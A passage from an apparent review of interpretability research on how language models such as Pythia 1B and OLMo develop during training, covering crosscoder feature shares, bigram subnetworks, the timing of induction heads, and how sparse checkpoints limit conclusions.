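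In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared three checkpoints at a time in three models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated the effect of removing each feature at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the feature's total across the three checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

In Pythia 1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level, but the features with the largest effects kept changing. A detector for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A detector for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off, so a stage boundary based on test scores would have missed it.

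The shares are less informative about the kind of change. They show how a feature's effect is distributed but not how large it is, so effects of 0.001 and 0.009 give the same shares as 0.1 and 0.9. Bayazit and colleagues also ignore the effect's sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks stable. They estimated the effects from gradients, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

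### Whether the bigram route survives

Ge and colleagues found that the early fall in the loss came almost entirely from learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Later, the model's predictions moved away from bigram statistics. As with the networks trained on Markov chains, this shift alone does not show whether the model dropped the bigram mechanism or built on it.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze a trained model and learned a mask that switches off most of its weights, so that the remaining weights reproduce bigram predictions. They then compared the full model's and the subnetwork's loss on each token with the loss of a true bigram table. The correlation was 0.63 for the full Pythia 1B and 0.96 for a subnetwork with only 0.17% of its weights, not counting the token embeddings. Most of the subnetwork's weights were in MLPs, with the largest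 share in the first layer.

Subnetworks that approximate bigram predictions existed throughout training. The best ones appeared at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model most resembled a bigram table and well after induction heads had appeared. The bigram subnetworks were apparently still improving after the model had begun copying. They later became harder to isolate. For subnetworks of 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation with bigram predictions fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reused those weights for subtler predictions.

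Removing the bigram subnetworks from finished models damaged their predictions badly, even when the subnetworks held less than 0.2% of the weights. This is better evidence that the full model uses them than their discovery alone, because the search can find fairly good bigram subnetworks even in untrained models, particularly when they are given trained embeddings. The removed weights may also serve other functions, so the damage can't measure the strength of the bigram route alone. Still, the evidence favours the view that copying was added to the bigram route rather than replacing it, and copying seems to have started while that route was still getting stronger.

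### What happens between checkpoints

Pythia's public checkpoints skip the period most useful for testing whether copying was new. The project saved weights at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. In Xu's main analysis, Pythia's circuit forms somewhere between steps 512 and 3,000. A separate check of the screen's noise level included step 1,000, where the strongest head already had a ratio of 125. The induction pattern must therefore have appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, in the first 0.7% of training, which agrees with the dates from Yin and Steinhardt and from Tigges and colleagues. The 2% figure is a result of which checkpoints the main analysis used.

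At step 512, the last checkpoint before the gap, head 4:4 attended to the correct token about four times as much as it would if its attention were spread evenly, which is slightly above the noise Xu measured at later checkpoints. Its output had also become much more varied by step 256, before any sign of the induction pattern. Xu did not switch the head off at these early steps, so we don't know whether it already affected copying. Because that ratio of attention then rose from 4 to 172, the head more likely gained a new computation than strengthened an existing one, but without that test we can't rule out strengthening.

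Gaps between checkpoints can also make a change look sudden. In OLMo, the share of heads that act as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training. Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints for each model. A crosscoder needs more compute as it covers more checkpoints, and when Ge and colleagues halved their number of checkpoints to 16, they found the same overall pattern with less detail in time. Ji and colleagues used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B to study their bracket circuit, but even these leave the gap after step 512.

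Training a new copy of a model and saving it more often, as Şahin and colleagues did every 100 steps, fills the gaps between checkpoints only for that copy. In another run, different heads may perform the same functions. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when the induction circuit had already formed, so the released weights cannot show whether copying began as a new computation or grew from a weaker one.
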